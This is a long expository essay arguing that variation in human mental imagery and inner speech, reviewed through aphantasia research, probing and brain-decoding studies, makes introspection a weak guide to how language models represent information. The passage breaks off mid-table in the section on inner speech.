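# Human cognitive diversity as a caution against reading AI models through introspection

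## Reasoning from one's own mind to a model's internals

People who solve the same problem often describe different inner processes. Two adults asked how many windows faced the street in the house where they grew up may both correctly answer five. One reports picturing the front of the house and counting along it. The other reports no picture, only the knowledge that there were two windows downstairs and three above. Psychologists use the word aphantasia when people report little or no voluntary visual imagery, and anendophasia when they report little or no inner speech, the experience of thinking in words.

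A large language model can also answer questions about scenes. It is a neural network, a program that learns from examples, and it learns by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Nobody designed the internal steps that lead it to an answer, so researchers have to look for them. The obvious place to start is their own minds. A researcher who would picture the house may suspect that the model holds something like a picture, and one who thinks in words may suppose that it works through sentences. Both guesses rest on introspection, which here means observing one's own mind and using it as a guide to other minds.

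The argument against trusting such guesses has five steps:

1. People who do about equally well on a task can report very different inner processes.
2. They usually don't notice the difference until someone asks.
3. So introspection does not settle the format of thought even among humans.
4. Language models differ from people more than people differ from one another.
5. So an introspective guess about the format of a model's representations needs independent evidence.

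The conclusion is modest. The guess may turn out right, but the fact that it feels natural counts for very little.

### Content and format

A representation is an internal state that carries information about something and that the system can use. Its content is what the information is about, and its format is how the state encodes that information.

The sentence "the cup is left of the plate", a photograph of the table, and a pair of coordinates for each object can all represent a cup standing to the left of a plate. Any of them is enough to answer the question "which one is on the left?", but they differ in what else they specify. A photograph has to show some gap between the cup and the plate, which the sentence doesn't specify. Subtracting the coordinates gives the gap, but they don't include the colour of the cup.

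The photograph is imagistic (other writers say pictorial or depictive) because its parts stand for parts of the scene and keep their spatial layout. The sentence is propositional because it states a relation in a structured, language-like way, without a spatial layout. The coordinates are neither. A language model's internal states are long lists of numbers, so they may not fit either category.

Philosophers have older terms for the distinction. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) separates the content of a representation from its vehicle, the internal state that carries the content. Format is a property of the vehicle. The paper criticizes AI researchers for using the word "feature" for both, sometimes meaning a pattern inside the network and sometimes the thing represented, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Which contents a model represents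 and what its vehicles are like are separate questions, and readers can easily mistake an answer to the first for an answer to the second.

### Why the differences between people stay hidden

The first step of the argument has decent support. *Artificial Phantasia* (2025) reviews research in which aphantasics perform as well as, or nearly as well as, people with imagery on a range of tasks that psychologists once thought required it. Aphantasics tend to report using verbal strategies. Moore and Schwitzgebel asked people what they experience as they read, and the answers varied widely, including inner speech, visual images, and the sight of the words on the page. These reports were at best weakly related to general cognitive abilities.

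In *Hidden Differences in Phenomenal Experience*, Lupyan, Uchiyama and colleagues (2023) describe how people with mental imagery and people without it both tend to assume, mistakenly, that everyone else is like them. They call the study of such differences a search for "unknown unknowns" and propose using the differences to stress-test theories of cognition. For example, a theory that people need a mental picture to count the windows of a house from memory would be challenged by someone who can count them without one.

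A difference that large can escape notice partly because people use the same words for different experiences. Lupyan points out in *What colour do you see?* that English speakers say "imagine" both for forming an image and for considering a hypothetical future, so a person without imagery can use the word without discovering that others mean it literally. Blake Ross, a co-creator of the Firefox browser, reached the age of 30 without discovering this. People without imagery also find other ways to remember what a room looked like, so their behaviour does not reveal the difference. Another reason is that people rarely ask each other about such experiences. When a photograph of a dress spread across the internet in 2015, about two-thirds of those polled saw it as white and gold and the rest as blue and black. Until then no one, including vision scientists, had known that this particular disagreement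 existed, although a single question is enough to expose it.

Professional training doesn't seem to help people much in noticing how their minds differ from others'. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens in a Mind That Can't 'See' Mental Images* (2024) describes how the vision scientist Sarah Shomstein discovered that she had no mind's eye when a seminar speaker asked the audience to imagine an apple. Zeman (2025), in *Aphantasia and hyperphantasia*, writes that psychology neglected people without waking imagery until recently, when a word for them was coined.

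The assumption that other minds work like one's own is called the typical mind fallacy. Scott Alexander (2009), in *Generalizing From One Example*, credits the term to his former professor David Berman, who illustrated it with a nineteenth-century dispute over whether mental images were real or a figure of speech. Francis Galton's surveys, which a later section covers, showed that each side was describing its own experience. Berman also suspected that much of the philosophy of mind consisted of philosophers building theories on their own experience, while others with different experience wondered why they disagreed. This is speculation about particular philosophers, but the mechanism is plausible. Alexander adds that the fallacy is hard to notice in oneself because the other person just seems confused or perverse.

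There is an awkwardness at step 3. The evidence that people differ consists largely of introspective reports, and the argument then tells us not to lean on introspection. The list of explanations in Phillips, in *Aphantasia reimagined*, helps to sort this out. Phillips asks how people who deny having imagery can perform normally on tasks that seem to need it, and sets out the replies now on offer:

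- They have imagery like everyone else's and describe it in an unusual way.
- They have it and their introspection misses it.
- They have imagery that is unconscious.
- They have none and use other strategies.

If the last reply is correct, formats differ between people, and one person's introspection is a poor guide to another person's format. If the imagery is present but unconscious, or introspection misses it, formats may be much the same, but introspection fails to reveal even a person's own format, which is worse. Only the first reply leaves introspection mostly intact, and even then a listener can't take the report at face value. Step 3 therefore holds for most outcomes of the dispute, without our having to decide whether aphantasics "really" lack images.

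Introspective reports still have some value as evidence. Lupyan contrasts reports of dreams with reports of inner speech. In a 1958 survey, only about 9 per cent of respondents said that their dreams contained colour, and a decade later a large majority did. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel concludes that at least some people must be badly wrong about their own dreams. Reports of inner speech, however, stay fairly stable over months, and differences in reported imagery and inner speech correlate with some differences in behaviour. People's reports can be good evidence about their own experience, but they are much weaker evidence about the format of the underlying states, and weaker still about anyone else's.

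### How far a model is from a person

Step 4 can seem too obvious to need defending. People have the same kind of brain, a body with eyes and hands, and a childhood, while a language model has an architecture that engineers chose and learns mostly from text. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) takes it as a premise that humans and machines form different concepts.

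*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a rival to the view that humans and models have different concepts. This hypothesis holds that all neural systems develop the same concepts and mechanisms once they are large enough, though they may also need to share an environment or a task. If that is true, the mismatch between human and machine concepts should shrink as models get larger. Hewitt and colleagues expect it to widen, because a system that outperforms people will have concepts that people lack.

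The argument holds even if there is a good deal of convergence, because two systems may sort the world into the same categories but encode those categories in different formats. Where researchers have measured convergence, their measurement is the independent evidence that step 5 requires.

### What researchers can measure

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out what models learn and why they behave as they do, beyond recording their outputs. Researchers do this by analyzing activations. An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one piece of text. In a modern model, the list contains thousands of numbers, with no labels to show what they represent.

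A linear probe is one way of reading the list. A researcher collects activations for many inputs, attaches a label of their own choosing to each, and fits a formula that predicts the label by multiplying each number by a weight and adding the results. Suppose, unrealistically, that the activation for a city's name has only two numbers, and that fitting a probe on several hundred cities gives the rule that latitude equals ten times the first number minus three times the second. Here is the rule applied to three cities not used in the fitting, with invented activations and rounded latitudes.

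| City | Activation | Probe's prediction | True latitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 6.0, 2.0 | 54 | 60 |
| Cairo | 3.6, 1.0 | 33 | 30 |
| Quito | 0.9, 2.0 | 3 | 0 |

R² measures how much better the probe's predictions are than guessing the average latitude, 30, for every city. Guessing the average misses by 30, 0 and 30 degrees, and the squares of those errors add up to 1,800. The probe misses by 6, 3 and 3 degrees, and the squares add up to 54. R² is one minus the ratio of the two sums, 1 − 54/1,800, or 0.97. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing the average scores 0. A bad probe can score below 0 on new cities.

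A probe score of 0.97 would show that the activations contain information about latitude. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that it would not show that the model uses this information, because later layers may never draw on it. A high score may also reflect the probe rather than the model, since a flexible enough probe can learn patterns unrelated to the label. One check is to train a second probe on random labels and see how much better the first one scores.

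Testing whether a model uses the information a probe finds requires a causal intervention. The researcher changes the activation, for instance by deleting the direction the probe found, and checks whether the model's output changes as predicted. If it does, the model was probably using something the researcher deleted, though imperfect deletion can also damage other information. If the output doesn't change, the test is inconclusive, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

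This is also why a probe result alone doesn't establish a representation in the sense defined above, which requires that the system can use the state. Machine-learning papers often call any activation pattern a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) defends this looser usage as good engineering practice, but notes that people are increasingly tempted to slide from it to the philosophical sense as models become more impressive.

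The probe reveals little about format. It shows that a weighted sum of the model's activations is enough to recover latitude, which is a geometric fact about the encoding. But a printed list of city coordinates, which is not a picture of the world, would also pass this test with a perfect score.

### Where human assumptions enter

Few interpretability researchers would say that they consult their own minds for data. Human assumptions get in by less visible routes.

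Reasoning from one's own mind can affect which questions researchers ask about a model. Barez and colleagues observe that most interpretability research studies concepts that people readily understand, and that concepts which matter to a model but fit no human category remain underexplored. In chess engines, for example, researchers had found correlates of familiar ideas such as king safety. Hewitt and colleagues describe later work in which researchers searched the chess program AlphaZero for concepts that human players did not have, found some, and taught them to four top grandmasters. The earlier studies were not wrong, but they had looked for concepts that players already knew.

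The choice of labels further limits what a probe can find. A probe trained on latitude can only predict latitude. It will still score well if the network arranges cities by some other quantity that correlates with latitude. If the network uses a scheme that doesn't match the labels, the probe may score badly, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the network has no such scheme.

When a researcher plots the predicted latitudes and longitudes, the result looks like a map, but the researcher supplied the axes. A table of the same predictions would support the same conclusions about content, and it would not tempt anyone to say that the model has a picture in its head.

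Last, researchers have to put the finding into words. In 2017 OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues don't think this is a bad label, but they would prefer a separate name for the machine's version, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody yet understands. They see the habit of finding human-like things in networks as a form of confirmation bias.

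Some of these routes are more suspect than others. A city's latitude can be checked without reference to anyone's inner life, so probing a model for it involves no introspection. Introspection enters at the next step, when someone infers that a model that encodes where cities are must represent them the way a person who can picture a map does.

Barez and colleagues list "introspective interpretability" among the field's approaches, meaning models interpreting themselves. This report uses "self-report" for the explanation a model gives when asked how it reached an answer, and keeps "introspection" for researchers examining their own minds. Self-report can fail for its own reasons, which the section on arithmetic covers, and a researcher could distrust it completely while still relying on introspection without noticing.

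### Aphantasia as a comparison for models

Writers on AI have used aphantasia both to compare models with humans and to question such comparisons. The cognitive neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield, in his book *These Strange New Minds*, calls language models trained only on text aphantasic. The neuroscientist Giorgio Gilestro points to human variation and asks, when someone says that a model does or does not think like a human, which human they mean.

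Summerfield's remark is a useful corrective for anyone who assumes that a model describing a beach must be picturing one, but it goes beyond the evidence as a claim about the format in which models represent scenes. Psychologists identify aphantasia by what people report and still disagree about what underlies those reports, so the label cannot establish how a model encodes a scene. The remark is also dated. Reason's *A Cognitive Neuroscientist's Take on How AI Models Think* (2026), a review of the book, mentions a later afterword in which Summerfield acknowledges that models had already improved, and many leading models now take in images as well as text.

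Gilestro's question is harder to put aside because it applies to ordinary test scores. Suppose a model counts the windows as accurately as the average person. If people who picture the house and people who picture nothing score about the same, the model's score cannot show which group it resembles, if either.

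## Aphantasia: people who report no mental images

In 1880 the British psychologist Francis Galton asked people to think of something definite, such as that morning's breakfast table, and describe the brightness, sharpness and colouring of the picture that came to mind. His cousin Charles Darwin replied that some of the objects were as distinct "as if I had photos before me". But many scientists answered that mental imagery was unknown to them. According to Zeman, Galton compared them to a colour-blind man who has never noticed his deficit.

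The philosopher Alexander Bain objected that people had always known that visual memory varies. Phillips explains that both men were instead startled that people who denied having images could still give lifelike descriptions of things they had seen. Some had become painters of Royal Academy rank.

Modern interest in the subject began in 2010, when the neurologist Adam Zeman and colleagues described MX, an architect who had suddenly lost the ability to visualize. After *Discover* magazine covered the case, 21 people got in touch to say they were like MX, except that they had never been able to visualize. Zeman's team coined the word aphantasia in 2015 by adding a negative prefix to *phantasia*, Aristotle's term for the mind's eye. About 17,000 people have contacted the laboratory since.

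### The vividness questionnaire

Most of this research relies on a successor to Galton's survey, the Vividness of Visual Imagery Questionnaire (VVIQ), which David Marks published in 1973. It asks people to picture four scenes, such as a rising sun, and rate four details of each from 1 to 5. A 1 means no image at all, only the knowledge that one is thinking of the object, and a 5 means an image as clear and vivid as normal vision. The sixteen ratings add up to a score between 16 and 80, and large samples average around 55 to 60.

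Researchers disagree about how low a score has to be to count as aphantasia, and have used cut-offs of 16, 23, 25 and 32. A person can score 32 by reporting dim images on every item (sixteen 2s), or moderately clear images on half the items and none on the rest (eight 3s and eight 1s). These may well be different conditions.

Estimates of how common aphantasia is depend on how faint imagery must be to count. Monzel, Digard and Zeman (2026), in *The diversity of consciousness*, put it at about 3 to 5 per cent of the population. Most of these people report faint imagery, and only about 0.7 per cent of the population report none. Many aphantasics also have weak or missing imagery in other senses. Estimates of the share of aphantasics who lack only visual imagery range from 10 to about 30 per cent.

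The questionnaire has the same weakness as Galton's, in that nobody can compare their images with someone else's. Two people with identical images could honestly rate them differently. Monzel and colleagues think, however, that people with no imagery can reliably report its absence. Even the minimum score of 16 may not mean that someone never has imagery. When Zeman's team asked people with that score whether they ever had brief flashes of imagery, 30 per cent said yes.

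### Tests that don't rely on ratings

A sceptic could therefore suspect that aphantasics have ordinary images and rate them harshly. Several experiments count against this.

One test of mental imagery uses binocular rivalry. When each eye is shown a different pattern, people usually see one pattern and then the other, rather than a blend. *Are there unconscious visual images in aphantasia?* (Purkart, Delem and colleagues, 2025) describes how Keogh and Pearson used this effect in 2018. Participants saw a letter cueing them to imagine either a red patch with horizontal stripes or a green patch with vertical stripes. They rated how vivid the image was, then were shown both patches at once, one to each eye, and reported which colour appeared first. For people with imagery, the patch they had just imagined tended to appear first. This priming effect was virtually absent in aphantasics.

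The priming test seems better at detecting whether someone has imagery than at measuring how much they have. Monzel and colleagues note that priming correlates with rated vividness across the whole population, but not among people in the typical range.

Wicken and colleagues (2021) measured skin conductance, which rises with sweating, while people read frightening stories. Conductance rose in people with imagery and stayed almost flat in aphantasics. Both groups reacted to frightening pictures, so the aphantasics could produce the response. The researchers also excluded trials in which a participant could not summarize the story, which makes inattention an unlikely explanation.

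The pupil provides a third measure, which people can't control at will. It shrinks when people imagine something bright, much as it does in real light. Lachlan Kay and colleagues found in 2022 that aphantasics' pupils responded normally to real light but not to imagined brightness. Their pupils did widen when they were asked to imagine four shapes instead of one. Pupils widen with mental effort, so Kay concluded, in comments published by the Paris Brain Institute, that the aphantasics were trying to imagine, "just not in a visual way".

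These results make it hard to dismiss aphantasia as a quirk of how people describe themselves. But the three experiments tested object imagery, which is imagining how things look, including their colour, their brightness and the appearance of a frightening scene. None tested whether aphantasics can imagine where things are.

Bainbridge and colleagues (2021) asked people to draw photographs of scenes from memory and then to copy them. Aphantasics drew fewer objects from memory than controls did, and in less detail, but copied just as well. The objects they did remember were the right size and in the right place, so their memory seemed poorer for objects but intact for layout.

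Phillips doubts even the second half of that. The aphantasics were also much less likely to draw things that had not been in the photograph, which suggests they were cautious about what they drew. Someone who draws only what they are sure of will produce a sparse sketch even if their memory is good. The same doubt applies to an eyewitness study in which aphantasics gave about 30 per cent less information than controls. According to Monzel and colleagues, the information they gave was no less accurate.

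### Normal performance without reported images

In the standard mental rotation task, people see drawings of two three-dimensional shapes and decide whether one is a rotated version of the other. People take longer the further apart the two orientations are, and they often say they turn the shape in their mind. This steady rise in response time became important evidence in the dispute between Stephen Kosslyn and Zenon Pylyshyn over whether mental images are picture-like. If rotation requires seeing a mental picture, aphantasics should struggle with the task.

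People with aphantasia can mostly still do mental rotation tasks. Phillips reviews a 2022 study by Pounder and colleagues in which aphantasics (VVIQ scores of 25 or less) showed the same pattern of speed and accuracy across angles as controls, though those with the minimum score were slower. In *Slower but more accurate mental rotation performance in aphantasia*, Kay, Keogh and Pearson (2024) tested a large group on block shapes and human figures. The aphantasics took longer on both tasks but made fewer errors, which the researchers link to differences in strategy.

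MX, the architect, shows how such a difference can appear in the data. According to *What Is Mental Imagery Good For?*, he was slightly more accurate than the controls but almost 40 per cent slower. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* reports that his response times rose between 0 and 40 degrees of rotation and then stayed essentially flat up to 160, whereas those of ten matched controls rose with the angle. MX said he was visually comparing the angles between the objects, which is slow but takes about as long for a large rotation as for a small one.

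MX may sometimes rotate things in his head. When Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested him on rotated letters, his response times followed the same pattern as the controls', and electrodes on his scalp picked up the signal that normally accompanies mental rotation. With mirror-reversed letters he was still accurate, but the signal was absent. The researchers inferred that he had switched strategy, while Phillips suggests that he may have started rotating at more variable times, so that averaging over trials hid the signal. If the researchers are right, MX used two methods on two versions of nearly the same task, and his accuracy didn't show which one he was using.

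Aphantasics match controls on other tasks too. In Pounder's study they were as good as controls at repeating a sequence of boxes that had changed colour on a screen. They were also as accurate at working out how many moves were needed to rearrange three coloured balls, though somewhat slower on the harder problems. Knight and colleagues (2022) tried to prevent the usual workarounds. They showed a striped patch for a quarter of a second, covered it with another pattern, and asked for its orientation nine seconds later. On half of the trials, participants also had to memorize a sequence of dots during the delay. People with the lowest possible VVIQ score did about as well as controls.

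Galton's puzzle remains, though the measurements are better. The sweat, pupil and rivalry results suggest that aphantasics lack something other people have, but the task results suggest that they don't need it for those tasks.

### Why do aphantasics perform so well?

The weakest of the replies Phillips lists is that aphantasics have ordinary images but describe them unusually. The reply has some plausibility because people have no shared standard for "vivid", but many aphantasics can compare one sense with another. Phillips, who is aphantasic, reports a good "mind's ear" and nothing like it for vision. Unusual wording could explain this only if it were limited to vision. It also would not stop a person from sweating over a frightening story.

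Under both the faulty introspection and unconscious imagery accounts, aphantasics have mental images they don't notice. That would explain their good performance, but unnoticed images should still affect the pupil and bias binocular rivalry. Michel and colleagues (2025) compare aphantasia to blindsight, in which people respond to things they say they cannot see. They suggest that aphantasics in the pupil and rivalry experiments may not have followed the instructions or engaged their imagery. The comprehension checks and the widening pupils make that hard to believe.

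Purkart and colleagues looked for unconscious images using a task that didn't ask anyone to imagine anything. Over 100 trials, 89 aphantasics and 62 controls learned that red patches had horizontal stripes and blue patches had vertical ones. Then a red or blue circle appeared for 150 milliseconds, followed by a striped patch, and participants pressed a key for the direction of the stripes. If a red circle automatically revives an image of horizontal stripes, people should answer faster when the stripes are horizontal. Only the controls did. The aphantasics also showed no priming in a second task that explicitly asked for an image.

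The researchers conclude that aphantasics can't generate the images at all. This is the most direct evidence so far against unconscious imagery, but it depends on assuming that the circle speeds up controls by reviving an image, rather than through some other association between colour and direction. Half of the test patches were black and white, which helps rule out simple colour matching.

Another reply is that aphantasics use different strategies. Some clearly do, and two results suggest that they store visual information in words. Most people remember vertical and horizontal lines better than slanted ones, but aphantasics in a study by Keogh and colleagues (2021) did not, as if they had stored a label like "two o'clock" instead of a picture. On another visuospatial task, MX got worse when he had to keep saying "the" aloud but not when he had to tap out a pattern, the reverse of what usually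 happens.

Verbal coding does not easily explain Knight's experiment, however, or the results of a brain-imaging study, *Working memory signals in early visual cortex* (Weber et al., 2024). Strong and weak imagers held images in memory over brief delays while the researchers recorded activity in early visual cortex, where the cortex first processes input from the eyes. From this activity, the researchers could reconstruct the remembered image equally well in both groups. The reconstructions also closely tracked how precise each person's answers were, which we would not expect if people used a purely verbal strategy.

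### Phillips's answer: spatial imagery survives

Phillips thinks the puzzle comes from treating imagery as one ability with one vividness scale. On this account, which Blazhenkova and Pechenkova first proposed in 2019, most people who score as aphantasic lack object imagery but have spatial imagery, so they can imagine where things are and how they are arranged. Spatial imagery is enough to rotate a shape or remember the tilt of some stripes, but it has no brightness for the pupil to react to and no colour to bias binocular rivalry. Since the VVIQ's questions are about things like sunrises and rainbows, someone with only spatial imagery could honestly answer "no image" every time.

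Brain injuries provide independent evidence for separating visual from spatial imagery. Farah and colleagues (1988) described a patient who did normally on mental rotation and on scanning an imagined map, but very badly on questions about the colours of things and the tails of animals. Other patients show the opposite pattern.

Questionnaires that ask about spatial imagery support the same conclusion. In a 2022 comparison of 30 aphantasics with 30 controls, Dawes and colleagues found large differences in reported object imagery but none in reported spatial imagery. When Palermo and colleagues gave 434 people a similar questionnaire, 3.1 per cent scored as lacking object imagery and 3.5 per cent as lacking spatial imagery, with one person lacking both. The VVIQ would tend to miss people who lack only spatial imagery.

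Answers to specific questions also predict performance better than answers to general ones. Dean and Morris (2003) found no relation between VVIQ scores and mental rotation, but people who said they could easily imagine the shapes in the test, or imagine them turning, tended to do better. So introspection was of some use when people were asked about the right kind of imagery.

This answer fits more of the evidence than the others do, and it matters here because it concerns format. A spatial image keeps the layout of a scene, so it is imagistic in the sense defined earlier even if it has no visual appearance. If Phillips is right, an aphantasic who says "I don't think in pictures" is correct about the experience, but it would be a mistake to infer that the underlying format must be propositional.

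The account is broad, though, because Phillips counts abstract layout, imagined touch and planned movements all as spatial imagery. An aphantasic who succeeds at a task could nearly always have used some form of it. Some tasks also need another mechanism. Phillips argues in *Spared spatial imagery solves the puzzle of aphantasia* that aphantasics compare the colours of foods by combining spatial imagery with general knowledge about objects. Purkart's result also fits the account a little awkwardly, because participants judged the direction of stripes, which is a spatial feature, and aphantasics showed no priming. Phillips could reply that a flashed red circle would, if anything, revive the look of the patch rather than an abstract sense of its tilt.

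Luo, Gao and Deng (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation vs. Rendering Dichotomy*, raise a more basic objection. They see no reason to insist that the spatial component is conscious, and if it is not, the account becomes hard to distinguish from one that appeals to unconscious imagery. They would say only that aphantasics use some sort of spatial representation, and they suspect that nobody can decide whether it should be called "imagery".

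### Physics without graphics

Balaban and Ullman (2025) draw a similar distinction using video games. A game engine has one module that works out how objects move and collide, and another that draws them on the screen. The first can run without the second, so a ball that rolls behind a wall keeps its speed and direction even though the program doesn't draw it. Balaban and Ullman propose that the brain also separates physical simulation from graphical rendering, and that in aphantasia the simulation works but the rendering is broken.

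Simulation, as Monzel and colleagues describe it, covers more than spatial imagery does. It includes what an object is made of and knowledge of its colour, so an aphantasic could represent an apple as red without anything in the mind looking red.

Balaban and Ullman ask why the brain would bother with rendering if simulation can do so much. In a 2026 reply, *Rendering aphantasia into the social realm*, Zeman, Digard and colleagues suggest that rendering may serve social life. Many aphantasics remember their own past as facts rather than reliving it. They tend to be less absorbed by fiction, feel less empathy in response to verbal descriptions, and take longer to recognize other people's emotions. Vivid shared memories help hold relationships together, so imagery might be useful socially even if it adds little to a rotation task. The evidence consists of associations, and Zeman and colleagues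 acknowledge many exceptions, including successful aphantasic artists. Still, it is a useful warning about the main puzzle, because "normal performance" has mostly meant performance on tasks that psychologists chose for studying shapes and patterns, and imagery may matter least in those tasks.

Luo and colleagues reject the split between simulation and visual experience. They argue that both draw on the same finely detailed representations, and that in aphantasia a later step fails to turn these into experience. As support, they cite a study of 12 people who became aphantasic after brain damage, all with lesions in areas connected to the left fusiform gyrus, a region involved in visual imagery. Much of the argument depends on a contested family of theories about consciousness. As with unconscious imagery, it is also unclear why, if all the visual detail is there, the pupil doesn't respond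 to it.

### Decoding an image that nobody reports seeing

In January 2025 Chang and colleagues published a study in *Current Biology* that seemed to show the missing images directly. The study included 14 people with aphantasia and 18 with typical imagery, according to *Mind blindness decoded*, the University of New South Wales's account of the work (Matson, 2025). Participants lay in a brain scanner and either looked at coloured striped patterns or tried to imagine them. The researchers then trained a program, called a decoder, to identify which pattern a participant was trying to imagine from activity in the primary visual cortex. A decoder does the same kind of job as the linear probe described earlier.

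The decoder worked on the aphantasics, who reported little or no imagery, because activity in their visual cortex still differed depending on what they were trying to picture. Joel Pearson, a co-author, said that aphantasics "do seem to have images of a sort", but that these are too weak or distorted to become conscious. He compared the brain to a computer that does the maths but never shows the result on a screen.

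A second test, called cross-decoding, complicates this reading. If imagining a pattern resembles seeing it, a decoder trained while people look at patterns should also work while they imagine them. Blomkvist reports in *Unconscious imagery in aphantasia?* that cross-decoding succeeded in the controls and failed in the aphantasics (Blomkvist counts 16 of them, not 14).

An example with invented numbers shows how a decoder could read the imagined patterns while one trained on seen patterns could not. Suppose the scanner measures the activity of just two patches of cortex, A and B.

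| | Red pattern | Green pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Either person, looking | A = 8, B = 2 | A = 2, B = 8 |
| Person with imagery, imagining | A = 4, B = 3 | A = 3, B = 4 |
| Aphantasic, trying to imagine | A = 4, B = 4 | A = 2, B = 2 |

A decoder trained on brain activity recorded while people look at the patterns could learn the rule "red if A is more active than B". The rule still works when the person with imagery imagines the patterns, because the activity is a fainter version of the activity during looking. It fails for the person with aphantasia, whose A and B are equally active for both patterns. But a new decoder trained on that person's own attempts to imagine them could learn the rule "red if A and B add up to more than 6" and classify every attempt correctly. Both people's activity therefore contains the information needed to tell the patterns apart, though it is arranged differently.

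Phillips notes that the controls' responses were concentrated on one side of the brain, while the aphantasics' were spread over both. The aphantasics' visual cortex also responded less strongly than the controls' when they were just looking at the patterns, so the groups may differ in more than imagination.

Scholz, Monzel and Liu replied in *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery* that the activity should not count as unconscious imagery, because it lacks the resemblance to perception that usually goes with imagery. Scholz and colleagues had set out four conditions for unconscious visual imagery elsewhere, which Monzel and colleagues summarize. The activity should occur in the visual system, differ from one imagined thing to another, resemble the activity of seeing that thing, and affect behaviour as conscious imagery does. The activity in Chang's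 aphantasics meets the first two conditions and fails the third. It also does badly on the fourth, because the study identified these people as aphantasic partly by their lack of rivalry priming.

The disagreement is partly about what the word "image" means. Pearson can say that a distorted image is still an image, and Scholz, Monzel and Liu can say that it isn't one if it no longer resembles seeing. Blomkvist considers two ways the activity might differ. The aphantasics' activity may have different content, in which case they are not representing the pattern as people do when they see it. Or it may have the same content in a different format, which is closer to the researchers' own suggestion that the representation is "warped" or "shifted". Blomkvist argues that the second option creates a problem, because people invoked unconscious imagery to explain how aphantasics rotate shapes and remember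 patterns, and that explanation relied on the format of ordinary imagery. Blomkvist thinks only further experiments can settle the question.

The decoder succeeded, but its success did not show whether the participants experienced anything or whether the activity was picture-like. The participants themselves reported experiencing little or nothing. These questions stayed open even though scientists have studied the human visual cortex for decades and the participants could answer questions about what they were doing.

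Other experiments suggest an even weaker link between decoding and experience. In *Sensory representations in primary visual cortex are not sufficient for subjective imagery* (2024), Cabbai and colleagues played evocative sounds to blindfolded participants. A decoder applied to activity in aphantasics' primary visual cortex succeeded when they merely listened, but did no better than chance when they deliberately tried to imagine what they had heard.

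### The case for shared machinery

The same evidence could support a more hopeful conclusion about reading other minds. People's brains may do much the same thing when they think about an absent object, with the large differences lying in what reaches awareness or in how people describe it. Weber's finding that remembered images are equally decodable in strong and weak imagers fits this view well, as does the rotation signal in MX.

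In the conference poster *Aphantasia*, Hong and Yoon (2026) decoded the orientation of stripes from the brain activity of three aphantasics as they saw, remembered and imagined the stripes. They conclude that aphantasics form the neural representation and lack only the experience. The sample is very small, and decoding orientation in each condition does not show that the imagined stripes had the same format as the seen ones. The imagery cue was a double-headed arrow showing the orientation, so a memory of the arrow might account for some of the signal.

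A larger study comes closer to contradicting Chang. In *Dissociating internal representations underlying knowing and experiencing*, Tian, Mao and colleagues (2025) showed people two pictures in a row, told them which one to hold in mind, and then asked whether a third picture matched it exactly. Aphantasics were as fast and accurate as people with imagery. Cross-decoding worked in this study. A program trained on brain activity recorded while people looked at pictures could identify whether they were later holding an animal or a large object in mind. In the regions where it succeeded, its average accuracy did not differ between the groups.

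Some of the disagreement may come from which brain areas each team decoded. Chang's team decoded stripes from the primary visual cortex, while Tian's successes with familiar objects came mostly from later visual areas, which respond to what an object is. Animals resemble one another more than they resemble large objects, both in appearance and in what people know about them. Tian and colleagues point out that either kind of similarity could make cross-decoding succeed. A decoder trained on seeing that also works on thinking therefore does not establish that the thought is visual.

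To separate the possibilities, they compared the brain activity with CLIP, a neural network trained on pictures and captions that processes images in one part and text in another. In several regions, the activity grouped objects much as CLIP's text part did, whether or not the person had imagery. In one region towards the back of the left side of the brain, it grouped them more as the image part did, and this pattern was associated with having imagery. If that holds up, people with and without mental images share most of the machinery for thinking about an absent object and differ in one part of it. Whether someone thinks in pictures may then depend on which part of their brain is examined.

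## Inner speech: people who report little or none

People who see mental pictures tend to assume that everyone does, and scientists have often made the same assumption about the inner voice. Perrone-Bertolotti and colleagues wrote in 2014 that "we all hear a voice inside our brain". Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) quote this remark in *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice* and say that people tend to reason from it that inner speech must be important if everyone has it. Some philosophers have proposed that at least some kinds of thought consist of natural language, and according to one theory, self-awareness requires inner speech.

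According to the encyclopedia entry *Inner Speech* (Fernyhough, 2026), the Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky developed an influential account of its origins almost a century ago. He thought that children first use language with other people, then talk to themselves aloud while working on a problem, and finally talk to themselves silently. Psychologists now credit inner speech with helping people to plan, pay attention, remember things and control their own behaviour. Some of the evidence comes from experiments that block it. People who have to alternate between adding and subtracting do worse if they must also keep repeating a word aloud, presumably because they can no longer remind themselves in words which operation comes next. Repeating a word does not make them worse at the task if a symbol or colour indicates the operation.

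Some designers of AI systems have adopted both the theory and the assumption. *MIRROR* (2025) describes a chatbot with a component called the Inner Monologue Manager, and cites research on inner speech as demonstrating that humans "maintain continuous self-directed narrative". The chatbot could work well even if many people have no such narrative. One way to investigate whether people need inner speech for planning and self-control is to find people who report little of it and see what they have trouble with.

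### Four tasks for people with little inner speech

Nedergaard and Lupyan started from a pool of 1,037 people who had already filled in a questionnaire about how they think. Among other things, these people had rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that they think about problems by holding a conversation with themselves. The researchers invited people with high and low scores, and ended up with 47 who reported a lot of inner speech and 46 who reported little. The two groups were similar in age, gender and education. Everyone did four tasks:

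- **Remembering words.** Five written words appeared one after another, and participants then typed them in order. Some lists had words that sound alike, such as "bought", "sort" and "wart". Others had words that look alike but sound different, such as "rough", "cough" and "dough".
- **Judging rhymes.** Participants saw two pictures, such as a bone and a cone, and decided whether the names of the objects rhymed.
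- **Switching.** Participants added 3 to one number, subtracted 3 from the next, and so on. In one version nothing on the screen told them which operation was due.
- **Comparing silhouettes.** Participants decided whether two black silhouettes of cats or dogs were identical. People usually take longer to tell two cats apart than to tell a cat from a dog, even when the shapes differ by the same amount. One explanation is that having the same name makes the two cats seem more alike.

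| | More inner speech | Less inner speech |
|---|---|---|
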